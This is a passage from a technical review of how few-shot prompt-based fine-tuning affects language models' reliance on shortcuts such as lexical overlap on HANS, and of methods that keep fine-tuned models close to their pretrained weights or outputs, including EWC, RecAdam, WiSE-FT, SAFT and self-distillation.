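| SNLI | Constituent | 95.3 | 17.6 |

The MNLI models averaged 98.7% on the supporting half and 7.4% on the opposing half, or 53% overall. They had reached only 66.7% on MNLI, so they picked up the shortcut long before they were good at the task. This is hard to reconcile with the gradual decline that Utama and colleagues describe, since both teams used the same model, prompt and learning rate. Differences in training length or HANS scoring could explain the discrepancy, but neither paper establishes whether they do.

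Kavumba and colleagues also shuffled the words of each sentence, which should make most pairs impossible to judge. The MNLI models still labeled about 90% of the supporting pairs "entailment". Their accuracy on the opposing pairs changed by less than four points for each heuristic, so word order hardly influenced their predictions.

The SNLI models are a partial exception. Shuffling the words cut their accuracy on opposing lexical overlap cases from 57.0% to 16.7%, which means they had been using word order for at least some of those pairs. Their overall HANS score was about 61.5%, close to the 62.6% that Utama and colleagues reported for zero-shot. So few-shot prompt-based fine-tuning doesn't always cause the same collapse, although the 57.0% has a standard deviation of 17.8 points.

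Accuracy on this category often varies widely. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports 100 fine-tuning runs of BERT on MNLI in which accuracy on opposing lexical overlap cases ranged from 5% to 55%, while the other five HANS categories stayed fairly stable. In 2026 Ravuru and Srivastava measured 9.5% for BERT-base on the same cases, with a standard deviation of 9.8. A median of five samples is therefore a rough estimate, and an average of three is even rougher.

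### A baseline that is too good to trust

Kavumba and colleagues also make a claim about a different shortcut, predicting the label from the hypothesis alone. For example, a hypothesis containing "not" is more likely to be a contradiction. To measure how common such cues are, they trained RoBERTa with a classifier head on only the hypotheses. It scored 90.1% on MNLI, compared with 53.9% in earlier work using fastText, a much simpler classifier.

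The hypothesis-only accuracy of 90.1% on MNLI isn't plausible, even though a stronger model should find more cues. RoBERTa-large scored 89.8% in the LM-BFF experiments when it saw both sentences and trained on the full dataset, and Bandel and colleagues got 89.3%. If the hypothesis-only figure were right, removing the premise would not lower accuracy. On SNLI, moving from fastText to RoBERTa raised hypothesis-only accuracy by only 4.9 points, to 71.9%. The MNLI model may have been given the premises by mistake, but this is a guess.

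The figure matters because Kavumba and colleagues used their hypothesis-only models to split the test data. They labelled the items that most of these models got right "with cues" and the rest "without cues". The prompted model scored 69.5% on the MNLI items with cues and 38.6% on those without. But if the premises did leak, the first group is the 90% of MNLI that is easy for RoBERTa, and the second is the hard or mislabelled remainder, on which almost any model would do worse.

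The 31-point gap on MNLI is therefore poor evidence of a shortcut, at least until someone replicates the baseline. The SNLI split is more believable (82.2% with cues and 67.1% without), although harder items could explain some of that gap too. None of this affects the HANS results, which don't use the split.

### Does the zero-shot score reflect understanding or a lean towards "no"?

Utama and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can destroy useful knowledge from pretraining. This assumes the zero-shot model had that knowledge, but a model without it that leans towards "no" would also do well on the half of HANS that opposes the shortcut.

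A calculation shows that a preference for one answer cannot be the whole explanation. Adding the accuracies on the two halves and subtracting 100 gives the percentage of entailed pairs that the model labels "entailment" minus the percentage of non-entailed pairs that it labels "entailment". This difference is zero for a model that ignores the input, whichever answer it prefers.

| RoBERTa-large | HANS total | Separation of the halves |
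|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | 62.6 | 25 points |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning on MNLI, K = 512 | 54.8 | 10 points |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning on MNLI, K = 16 (Kavumba and colleagues) | 53.1 | 6 points |

The zero-shot model distinguished the halves to some extent, and the fine-tuned models did so less. But 25 points out of a possible 100 is not much, and it is about what one would expect from the model's MNLI score. Utama and colleagues point out that zero-shot accuracy is higher on HANS than on MNLI, but chance is 50% on HANS and 33% on MNLI. The zero-shot model covers 25% of the distance from chance to a perfect score on HANS and 27% on MNLI. After training at K = 512, the model covers 10% and 77%, respectively.

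A tendency to answer "non-entailment" could still account for much of the accuracy on the opposing half. Utama and colleagues tabulate only the total, and a total of 62.6% could mean 62.6% on both halves, or 35.2% on the supporting half and 90% on the opposing half. Their scoring also favours "non-entailment" when a model is unsure, because "Yes" must score higher than "Maybe" and "No" combined. High accuracy on the opposing cases before training is therefore weak evidence of understanding.

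Experiments on a much larger model suggest that this kind of bias toward one answer is real. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes testing a 530-billion-parameter decoder on HANS without fine-tuning it on the task. Zero-shot, the model strongly preferred one of the two answers, and by default it relied on word overlap and shared subsequences. With two solved examples in the prompt, it scored 70.2%. The score rose to 73% when both examples came from the "entailment" class, and to 78.6% with more examples and an adjusted decision threshold. Adjusting the threshold corrected for the bias without changing the model, so the plain accuracy had understated how well the model could distinguish the two classes.

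The same problem complicates the fine-tuned scores. Suppose that after training, a model gives "entailment" a probability of 98% on entailed pairs and 85% on non-entailed ones. It answers "entailment" every time and scores 50%, although a threshold of 90% would classify every pair correctly. RoBERTa-large may have fallen from 62.6 to 54.8 because it forgot something, or because its answers shifted so far towards "Yes" that the usual threshold no longer separates the pairs. Penalising changes to the pretrained weights recovers part of the drop, but it would do so under either explanation. Comparing how each model ranks the pairs, without a fixed threshold, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

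The Scramble Test adds little on this question. In Utama and colleagues' example, the entailed hypothesis is an exact copy of the premise, so a model could identify it without understanding the comparison. A model could also score above 50% on HANS without understanding the sentences. HANS uses just 30 sentence patterns, and a model might react to a word such as "if" without working out what it implies.

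### More data or more training?

When the number of epochs (passes through the training data) is fixed, a larger training set also means more weight updates. To separate the two effects, Utama and colleagues trained on 32 examples per class for 10 to 50 epochs, and on 512 per class for 1 to 9 epochs. Both times, accuracy on the opposing half fell almost immediately and then levelled off. With batches of eight examples, one epoch on 512 examples per class takes 192 updates, the same as 16 epochs on 32 per class. At an equal number of updates, the model trained on the smaller set scored higher on HANS. They concluded that the amount of data matters more than the number of updates.

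Their explanation is that a larger sample contains more pairs that support the heuristic and hardly any that oppose it. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) counted 2,139 supporting and 241 opposing pairs with complete word overlap in MNLI's training data, close to the earlier counts by McCoy and colleagues. A random sample at K = 512 should therefore contain about eight supporting pairs and one opposing pair, which fits the explanation.

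Training pairs with complete overlap can't explain the shortcut at K = 16. About three in four training samples of that size would contain no such pair, yet the models that Kavumba and colleagues trained on MNLI answered "entailment" to 93% of the test cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The models may have learned the shortcut from partial overlap, which is far more common. Or the pretrained model may already associate similar sentences with "Yes", with a little training strengthening the association.

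Kavumba and colleagues saw a clearer effect of training set size on COPA, where the task is to choose the more plausible cause or effect. They compared items whose answer choices contain giveaway cues with items that lack them. With 32 training examples, the prompted model scored 77.7% with cues and 76.8% without. With 100 examples, it scored 84.6% and 80.0%, so the cues had begun to help.

Bandel and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion about training time. They fine-tuned models without prompts on all of MNLI, more than 390,000 pairs, and found that longer training made the models stop relying on the lexical overlap heuristic. The table shows their median results over six runs on the lexical overlap part of HANS, and the average of the two halves.

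| Model | Epochs | MNLI | Supporting | Opposing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 50.5 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 52.8 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 59.4 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 75.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 87.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 90.6 |
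| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 96.0 |

The RoBERTa-base results are the best evidence that training time matters. On the same data, five more epochs raised accuracy on the opposing cases from 9.7% to 76.8% and barely lowered it on the supporting ones. Accuracy on the ordinary MNLI test set rose by only 1.2 points.

The BERT-base result is less convincing. Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the heuristic as the score on examples that support it minus the score on examples that oppose it. For BERT-base, this difference fell from 93.7 to 18.5, but average accuracy rose by only about two points. The model no longer answered "entailment" to nearly everything, but it hardly got better at distinguishing entailment from non-entailment.

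The two sets of results come from very different amounts of training. In the longest run at K = 512, Utama and colleagues showed the model 13,824 examples, counting repeats, which is less than 4% of one epoch on the full dataset. Their sample also contained only about one opposing pair with complete overlap, so extra epochs repeated almost nothing useful. Six epochs on all of MNLI show the model about 241 such pairs, six times each.

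Bandel and colleagues add that some of their models relied on the heuristic much more in the middle of the first epoch than at its end. The few-shot experiments may therefore have stopped training after the models picked up the shortcut but before they could drop it. If so, RoBERTa-large's HANS score would fall over the first 1,500 or so examples and recover before 390,000. This is a guess based on two experiments that used different training methods, and neither measured the score over that whole range.

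Model size helped too, and Bandel and colleagues suspect that pretraining is the reason. They measured models' perplexity (how badly a model predicts a text) on sentences that a group of language models had rated as likely or unlikely. RoBERTa-large's perplexity was 8% lower than RoBERTa-base's on the likely sentences and 33% lower on the unlikely ones. A model that predicts unusual text better may also learn more from a few unusual training examples.

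Neither a larger model nor longer training solved the paraphrase version of the problem. After six epochs of training on QQP, RoBERTa-large correctly classified 94.8% of the PAWS paraphrases but only 23.9% of the non-paraphrases.

### Do newer models still do it?

Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, ran the few-shot experiment on OPT, a family of decoders with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model through a yes/no prompt on up to 128 MNLI examples, excluding neutral pairs, and tested it on the lexical overlap part of HANS. In the smallest models, more data raised MNLI accuracy, but HANS accuracy stayed low, as in the 2021 results. In the larger models, more data raised HANS accuracy.

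The larger models' results depend on which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) one evaluates. When Mosbach and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the best HANS accuracy, most runs of the models with at least 6.7 billion parameters did at least as well on HANS as on MNLI. When they picked by in-distribution accuracy, only the largest models did well on HANS. The final checkpoint of an MNLI run usually did poorly. Choosing by HANS accuracy shows how well a model can do, but a developer who doesn't know about the shortcut has no reason to choose that way. A developer who does know about it may need only a few examples, since 50 random HANS examples were enough to tell the good checkpoints of the 13-billion-parameter model from the bad ones.

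The same experiments suggest that leaving the weights unchanged does not protect a model from the shortcut. With 16 MNLI examples and checkpoints chosen by in-distribution accuracy, the fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model scored 8 points higher on HANS than the same model with the examples in its prompt. At 30 billion parameters there was no difference. Most of the smaller models stayed near chance on HANS with in-context examples.

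Newer models can still learn the shortcut. Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with a classifier head on between 5,000 and 391,722 MNLI examples, then continued training it on pairs written by another copy of the model. In one version, they selected those pairs so that every entailment pair had complete word overlap and no other pair did. Accuracy on lexical overlap cases that contradict the shortcut then dropped towards zero. They made this dataset deliberately extreme, and unfiltered model-written pairs did not consistently have this effect.

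Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the most recent figures for both halves of HANS in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*. They trained LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,000 MNLI examples, written as chat prompts with the label as the response. They used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model and leaves its original weights fixed.

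| Model | Training | MNLI, two labels | HANS, supporting | HANS, opposing | HANS, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | Plain | 92.0 | 99.9 | 39.2 | 69.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | Advice in the prompt | 91.7 | 98.9 | 42.3 | 70.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | Contrastive | 91.5 | 98.7 | 47.5 | 73.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Plain | 92.8 | 99.2 | 45.1 | 72.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Advice in the prompt | 92.8 | 99.5 | 43.4 | 71.5 |
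| Qwen 2.5 7B | Contrastive | 92.9 | 99.0 | 50.3 | 74.7 |

With plain training, both models did far better on the opposing cases than RoBERTa-large did at K = 16, but they still got most of those cases wrong and almost every supporting case right. Their higher MNLI scores aren't comparable with the 84.3% from 2021, because Gao, Zhang and colleagues merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into one label, so a model could score about 67% by answering "non-entailment" every time.

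They report no HANS scores for the two models before fine-tuning. The experiment therefore shows that the shortcut is present after fine-tuning, but not whether fine-tuning introduced, strengthened or weakened it.

Telling the models about the shortcut helped LLaMA a little but didn't help Qwen. In the "advice" condition, each training prompt began with a warning not to answer "entailment" merely because the hypothesis reuses the premise's words, but the test prompts omitted the warning. Accuracy on the opposing cases rose by 3.1 points for LLaMA and fell by 1.7 for Qwen.

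The contrastive method uses the warning differently. It computes the loss on each example three times: with no advice (L₀), with the good advice (L₊) and with bad advice that recommends the shortcut (L₋). It then combines them:

L = L₀ + λ(L₊ − 0.1 · L₋)

Because of the minus sign, training makes the correct label less likely when the bad advice is present. The weight λ was between 0.3 and 1. This training raised accuracy on the opposing cases by 8.3 points for LLaMA and 5.2 for Qwen, with little change on MNLI. Even then, Qwen got only about half of the opposing cases right, and LLaMA slightly fewer.

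## How far does keeping the weights near the pretrained model restore robustness?

Penalising changes to the pretrained weights restores part of the lost robustness. For RoBERTa-large, it recovered about two thirds of the drop on HANS and about a third of the drop on PAWS and the Scramble Test, while lowering scores on the ordinary test sets by at most 1.6 points. The approach is limited because the penalty pulls the model towards the zero-shot model, which was never very robust.

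### Deriving the penalty

Utama and colleagues treat the problem as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities as it learns a new task. As a remedy, they adapt elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) developed in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* for training one network on several tasks in sequence.

EWC starts from Bayes' rule. Let A be the data for the old task, B the data for the new one, and θ the network's weights. The most probable weights given both datasets maximise

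log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant

The term log p(B | θ) is the ordinary loss on the new task with its sign reversed. The term log p(θ | A) contains everything the old data imply about the weights, but nobody can compute it exactly for a large network. EWC approximates it near θ*, the weights at the end of the old training. If θ* is a minimum of the old loss, the slope there is zero, so small changes to the weights raise the old loss by roughly

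½ Σ H_ij (θ_i − θ_i*)(θ_j − θ_j*)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. For a model with hundreds of millions of weights, H is far too large to store. EWC keeps only the diagonal and estimates each entry with the Fisher information F_i, the average squared slope of the log-probability with respect to weight i on the old data. The loss becomes

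L = L_B + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that is stiffer for the weights that matter most to the old task. Suppose one weight has a Fisher value of 9 and another has a value of 1. Moving the first away from its old value adds nine times as much to the penalty as moving the second by the same amount.

Computing F_i requires the old data, and the pretraining data of a language model are often unavailable or too large to use. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Recall and Learn*, therefore replace all the Fisher values with a single constant, which removes the need for the data. Utama and colleagues use this version:

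L = α L_FT + (1 − α)(λ/2) Σ (θ_i − θ_i*)²

L_FT is the cross-entropy on the label words and θ* is the pretrained model. They set λ to 5,000 and the learning rate to 0.00001, so a plain gradient step on the penalty alone would close 5% of the gap between each weight and its pretrained value.

The simplification drops the Fisher weights, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues found essential to EWC. They trained a network to read handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. A uniform penalty preserved performance on the old task fairly well, but it restricted every weight equally, so the network couldn't learn the new task properly. With Fisher weights, the network learned both. A replication under the same title, by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting while only slightly impairing learning of the new task. A uniform penalty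 also doesn't single out the weights that produce RoBERTa's zero-shot performance, so it was not obvious that it would work on MNLI.

Gradually relaxing the penalty probably helps. Chen, Hou and colleagues built this into RecAdam, a variant of the standard Adam optimizer, by raising α along an S-shaped curve:

α(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t counts weight updates, k sets the curve's steepness, and t₀ is the update at which α reaches 0.5. Utama and colleagues set k to 0.01 and t₀ to 60% of the run. In a run of 1,000 updates, α would start at 0.002, reach 0.5 at update 600, and end at 0.98. The model would stay close to its starting point for the first few hundred updates, and by the end the penalty would have almost no weight.

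RecAdam also applies the penalty separately from Adam's usual scaling, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. If the penalty were scaled too, it would pull weights with large gradients toward their pretrained values less strongly than other weights.

Chen, Hou and colleagues tested RecAdam on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. RecAdam raised BERT-base's average score from 83.2 to 84.3, with most of the gain on tasks with fewer than 10,000 training examples. Those scores are all in-distribution. The researchers measured forgetting as the distance between the fine-tuned and pretrained weights. RecAdam's penalty reduces that distance by design, so a small distance doesn't show that the model kept any particular ability.

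### What the penalty recovers

Utama and colleagues compared the penalty with a simpler way to limit change, which is to freeze part of the network. They froze the word embeddings and the lowest 6, 12 or 18 of RoBERTa-large's 24 layers. All the fine-tuned models in the table use a prompt and K = 512.

| RoBERTa-large | MNLI | HANS | QQP (F1) | PAWS (F1) | SNLI | Scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
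| Zero-shot prompt | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| With the penalty | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
| 6 layers frozen | 84.2 | 52.9 | 82.1 | 32.7 | 87.9 | 50.1 |
| 12 layers frozen | 83.5 | 54.3 | 81.9 | 35.3 | 87.1 | 50.5 |
| 18 layers frozen | 76.5 | 61.6 | 78.6 | 35.6 | 84.5 | 45.3 |

The penalty improved all three challenge scores but lowered scores by 1.6 points on MNLI, 0.6 on QQP and 0.5 on SNLI. It restored 69% of the lost zero-shot advantage on HANS (5.4 of 7.8 points), 34% on PAWS (7.5 of 22.2) and 36% on the Scramble Test (5.3 of 14.6). The PAWS figure is the least certain because it is unclear which class its F1 score refers to.

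The HANS result looks less impressive when measured by how well the model separates the two halves of the test set. On this measure, the penalised model scores 20 points out of a possible 100, compared with 10 after plain fine-tuning and 25 for the zero-shot prompt.

Freezing layers worked less well than the penalty. With 6 or 12 layers frozen, the model did slightly worse on HANS than with plain fine-tuning, so the upper half of the network is enough to learn the shortcut. With 18 frozen, HANS improved by 6.8 points, but MNLI accuracy fell by 7.8 and the Scramble score also dropped. Linear interpolation between the results for 12 and 18 frozen layers gives a HANS score of about 55% at 82.7% MNLI accuracy. The penalised model scored five points higher on HANS at the same MNLI accuracy.

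The penalty helped most at moderate training sizes, around K = 32, and on the lexical overlap part of HANS. Utama and colleagues saw a similar peak on the other two dataset pairs.

The annealing schedule may explain part of this. With batches of eight, ten epochs on 32 MNLI examples per class take 120 updates, and α would rise from 0.33 to 0.62, leaving the penalty with 38% of the weight at the end of training. Five epochs at K = 512 take 960 updates, and the penalty's weight would end at 2%. These run lengths are illustrative. If the schedule is responsible, keeping a stronger penalty to the end might recover more robustness at K = 512, but it would probably lower MNLI accuracy further.

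### Other ways to stay close in weight space

Li, Grandvalet and Davoine proposed the uniform penalty for image networks in 2018, before RecAdam, under the name L2-SP ("SP" for "starting point"). L2-SP keeps the strength of the penalty constant and applies ordinary weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, to any new output layer. Prompt-based fine-tuning adds no such layer, so a single penalty can cover the whole model.

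Mixout, which Lee, Cho and Kang proposed in 2019, repeatedly resets randomly chosen weights to their pretrained values during training instead of using a penalty. It resembles dropout, which sets random units to zero. The model has to work with random mixtures of pretrained and fine-tuned weights, which discourages it from relying on large changes to a few weights. Chen, Hou and colleagues credit Mixout with reducing forgetting in BERT.

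WiSE-FT leaves training alone and averages the weights afterwards:

θ = (1 − a) θ_pretrained + a θ_fine-tuned

A developer can try many values of a without training again. The evidence comes from images. *SAFT* (Nguyen, Uhlich and colleagues, 2024) tested WiSE-FT on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, after fine-tuning on 16 images per class from ImageNet. Across four shifted versions of ImageNet, the pretrained model had an average accuracy of 57.2%, the fully fine-tuned model 56.2% and WiSE-FT 60.6%. WiSE-FT was also the most accurate of the three on ImageNet itself, so averaging two models' weights can produce a model that is more accurate than either.

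Prompt-based fine-tuning is well suited to WiSE-FT because every fine-tuned weight has a useful pretrained counterpart, whereas a new classifier head can only be averaged with its random starting values. Testing WiSE-FT on HANS would take little compute, since one fine-tuned model would be enough to trace the whole trade-off between HANS and MNLI accuracy.

SAFT (Sparse Adaptation for Fine-Tuning) changes only a tiny share of the weights. It computes the gradient of the new task's loss with respect to each weight, averages it over the training data, then fine-tunes the weights with the largest averages and freezes the rest. Unlike EWC, which protects the weights that mattered to the old task, SAFT chooses which weights to change by their importance to the new task.

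Part of the benefit comes from changing so few weights. On the shifted ImageNet sets, training a random 0.1% of the weights gave 58.4% average accuracy, compared with 56.2% for full fine-tuning and 61.3% for training the weights SAFT selects.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested SAFT on language, using the BOSS benchmark, which pairs one training dataset per task with three out-of-distribution test sets. They fine-tuned T5-large on MNLI and changed 0.025% of its weights. Average accuracy on the three other NLI datasets rose from 46.2% with full fine-tuning to 48.2%, while accuracy on MNLI fell from 89.3% to 86.7%. The share of trained weights differs between tasks, and they report the best out-of-distribution results. This may slightly overstate SAFT's advantage, since full fine-tuning has no such setting.

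### Anchoring the outputs instead

Two models can have very different weights but nearly the same outputs, and a small change to certain weights can alter the outputs a lot. Some methods therefore limit changes in the model's predictions.

Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Minifinetuning*, do this with corrective self-distillation. A frozen copy of the original model predicts each word of the training text. The method adjusts that prediction just enough to favour the correct word and trains the model to match the result. When the frozen copy's top choice is wrong, the target is

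p_target = (1 − c) p_original + c · (all probability on the correct word)

c = (p_top − p_correct + τ) / (1 + p_top − p_correct)

This choice of c makes the correct word exactly τ more probable than the word that previously ranked first. If the correct word already ranked first, the method raises its probability by τ, up to 1. Setting τ to 1 gives ordinary fine-tuning, and Belcak and colleagues used 0.25 in their main experiments.

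They studied general text, but the arithmetic is easy to see with NLI label words. Suppose the original model gives "Yes" 60%, "Maybe" 30% and "No" 10%, and the correct answer is "Maybe". Then c is 0.55 / 1.30 ≈ 0.42, and the target becomes 35% "Yes", 60% "Maybe" and 6% "No". "Maybe" is now the most likely answer, and "Yes" is still six times as likely as "No". Ordinary fine-tuning would instead aim for 100% "Maybe".

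Belcak and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.1 billion parameters on 4 million tokens of medical text. They measured perplexity, so lower is better:

| Method | Improvement on medical text | Deterioration on general text |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 9.3% | 0.7% |
| LoRA | 8.2% | 1.6% |
| Corrective self-distillation | 8.2% | 0.2% |
| Full fine-tuning with general text mixed in | 8.4% | 0.1% |

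LoRA trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, yet it caused more than twice as much deterioration. Limiting the number of trainable parameters evidently doesn't guarantee that a model's predictions stay close to the original ones. Mixing in general text worked best, but it requires suitable data.

The experiment measured how well the models predict text, and a model could have good perplexity on general text while still relying heavily on a shortcut on HANS. The method also constrains outputs only on the training inputs. A small MNLI sample contains hardly any pairs like those in the half of HANS where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, so the model could match every target and still learn the wrong rule for those pairs.

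### Does distance from the base model predict forgetting?

Recent work on forgetting supports the idea that outputs are the better thing to measure. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model forgets, and settled on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the base model's outputs and the fine-tuned model's outputs on the new task:

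KL = Σ p_base(y) · ln( p_base(y) / p_tuned(y) )

The sum is over possible answers y, and the result is averaged over the new task's inputs. The original model above gives 60% to "Yes", 30% to "Maybe" and 10% to "No". If training moves it to the corrected target, the divergence is 0.18. If training instead moves it to 98% "Maybe", 1.5% "Yes" and 0.5% "No", the divergence is 2.16. Both trained models give the correct answer, but the second is twelve times as far from the original by this measure.

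Shenfeld and colleagues ran their most detailed test on a small network that had learned to classify clothing images and to tell odd digits from even ones. They trained it further on the digits and measured how much it forgot about classifying clothing. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Curves based on the size of the weight changes explained between 34% and 58%, depending on how they measured size. In language models with 3 billion parameters, KL divergence explained 71%.

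This finding raises doubts about the penalty used by Utama and colleagues, which limits a quantity that predicted forgetting poorly. EWC is better justified in principle, because for small weight changes the Fisher-weighted distance approximates the KL divergence on the data used to compute the Fisher values. Replacing those values with a constant removes that connection. But even the Fisher-weighted distance explained only 58% of the variation in forgetting in the small network, perhaps because the weight changes were too large for the approximation to hold.

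Shenfeld and colleagues used this result to explain why reinforcement learning tends to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce answers from an outside source, while in reinforcement learning the model generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. When many answers are equally good, reinforcement learning tends to settle on those that were already fairly likely, which keeps the KL divergence small. Supervised fine-tuning can also keep it small if the answers are well chosen. In the small network, training on the correct labels that were closest to the base model's own predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

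The difference can be large. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers raised MMLU accuracy by 11.1 points but lowered the average on other tasks by 38.5. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, raised MMLU accuracy by 14.6 points without lowering that average. For Qwen 2.5 7B, supervised fine-tuning gained 9.4 points on MMLU and lost 14.6 on the other tasks, while GRPO gained 8.4 and lost 0.2.

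Chen, Razin and colleagues also attribute the difference to training on the model's own current answers, but they are less convinced that KL explains it. The link between KL and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments, and removing the explicit KL penalty from GRPO made little difference in most cases. Supervised fine-tuning improved considerably when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each epoch, but answers from the original model alone were not enough.

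Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific mechanism in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*. The answers "4", "four" and "The answer is 4" are all correct for 2 + 2, but a teacher may consistently prefer one. They prove that, in a simple linear model under stated conditions, learning such a preference can cause errors on an earlier task even when every training answer is correct. Reinforcement learning that rewards any correct wording avoids this.

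These explanations don't apply well to the shortcut in few-shot NLI. Prompt-based fine-tuning with a fixed verbalizer allows only one word per label, so the model has no choice of wording to learn. Each training pair also has only one correct label, so reinforcement learning can't choose the answer closest to the original model from several equally good ones.

Reinforcement learning may even have a disadvantage, according to the mathematical analysis by Liang and colleagues. When reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning start from the same weights and see the same example, they push the model's choice of answer in the same direction, but the reinforcement learning update is the supervised update multiplied by the probability of a correct answer. If a model that relies on word overlap gives the correct label a probability of 10% on one of the rare MNLI pairs that contradict the shortcut,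 the reinforcement learning update from that pair would be a tenth as large as the supervised one. The analysis covers a basic form of reinforcement learning, and GRPO rescales its updates, so only an experiment could settle whether this difference matters for HANS.

The kind of forgetting also differs. Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen, Razin and colleagues measured performance on unrelated tasks, such as programming or following instructions. HANS tests the same task the model is trained on, using sentence pairs for which a shortcut learned from the training data gives the wrong answer. A model could keep its other abilities and still learn the shortcut.

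### Closeness preserves mistakes too

The main objection to all these methods is that staying close to the pretrained model preserves its errors along with its strengths. If a model already relies on word overlap before fine-tuning, as Megatron-Turing did, these methods would help preserve that shortcut.

The BOSS results for individual datasets illustrate the problem. These are T5-large's accuracies on the three out-of-distribution NLI datasets: ANLI, ContractNLI (based on legal contracts), and WANLI (written by people and a language model together).

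| T5-large | ANLI | ContractNLI | WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 33.0 | 45.7 | 19.2 |
| Full fine-tuning on MNLI | 37.2 | 38.8 | 62.7 |
| SAFT | 30.3 | 57.4 | 56.8 |

SAFT's higher average comes entirely from ContractNLI, the one dataset where the zero-shot model beat the fully fine-tuned one. On the other two datasets, where full fine-tuning improved on the zero-shot model, SAFT scored six to seven points lower than full fine-tuning. The pattern is the same in toxicity detection, where SAFT gained nine points on the one dataset where the zero-shot model was ahead and lost points on the other two.

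On sentiment analysis and question answering, SAFT beat full fine-tuning on all six out-of-distribution datasets, even though the zero-shot model was far behind on each. These gains were 0.4 to 3 points, compared with 19 on ContractNLI. Limiting changes to the weights can help even when the pretrained model is poor at the task, perhaps by reducing overfitting, but the largest gains came where the model already had useful ability at the task.

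Results from training on much more data support the same conclusion. Bandel and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large models on all of MNLI, and the models largely overcame the lexical overlap heuristic without any penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. A strong penalty might have prevented that.

A penalty is therefore most promising when labelled data are scarce and the pretrained model already does better on the difficult cases than a fine-tuned one. A developer can check the second condition before choosing a method by running the zero-shot prompt on a challenge set. For BERT-large, even fully restoring its zero-shot performance on HANS would gain only about five points.

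## Does prompt-based fine-tuning transfer better to new datasets than a classifier head?

Prompt-based fine-tuning often transfers somewhat better than a classifier head when training data are scarce. The advantage shrinks as the training set grows, and on some pairs of datasets it never appears. The amount of data needed to close the gap seems to depend on the pretrained model. With BERT-base, the two methods converged at about 1,000 training examples for NLI and about 130 for sentiment analysis. With RoBERTa, prompt-based fine-tuning still transferred better on sentiment analysis at 1,000 examples.

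### Comparing models that learn at different speeds

Prompted models learn faster from small training sets, so Liu and colleagues compare the methods at equal in-distribution accuracy, even if one method needed far more data to reach it.

They draw random subsamples of different sizes from the training set and fine-tune a model on each. The best learning rate and batch size can depend on the amount of data, so they retune both for every size and keep the model with the best in-distribution accuracy. Each method's sample-efficiency curve plots in-distribution accuracy against the number of training examples. Its robustness curve plots out-of-distribution accuracy against in-distribution accuracy, and a higher curve means higher effective robustness.

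Interpolation estimates accuracies that fall between those of the trained models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with a classifier head scores 60% on MNLI and 50% on SNLI after training on a small subsample of MNLI, and 70% and 62% after training on a larger one. A prompted model scores 64% on MNLI and 56% on SNLI. A straight line between the classifier head's two results gives 54.8% on SNLI at 64% on MNLI, so the prompted model's advantage is 1.2 points. Liu and colleagues average this difference over the range of in-distribution accuracies that both methods cover.

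### Where the advantage runs out for BERT-base

In the 2023 revision of their paper, Liu and colleagues found that prompt-based fine-tuning raised BERT-base's average robustness only when training data was scarce. With about 1,000 examples for NLI and 130 for sentiment, it performed much like a classifier head.

When trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI, the prompted model was no more robust than a model with a classifier head. It needed fewer examples to reach a given MNLI accuracy, but at that accuracy it did no better on SNLI.

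This is a problem for the intuitive argument that prompt-based fine-tuning should be more robust because it needs fewer examples. A model that has seen few SNLI examples has had little chance to learn the dataset's quirks, such as the word "cat" being a strong sign of contradiction. But a method might also need fewer examples because it learns such quirks faster.

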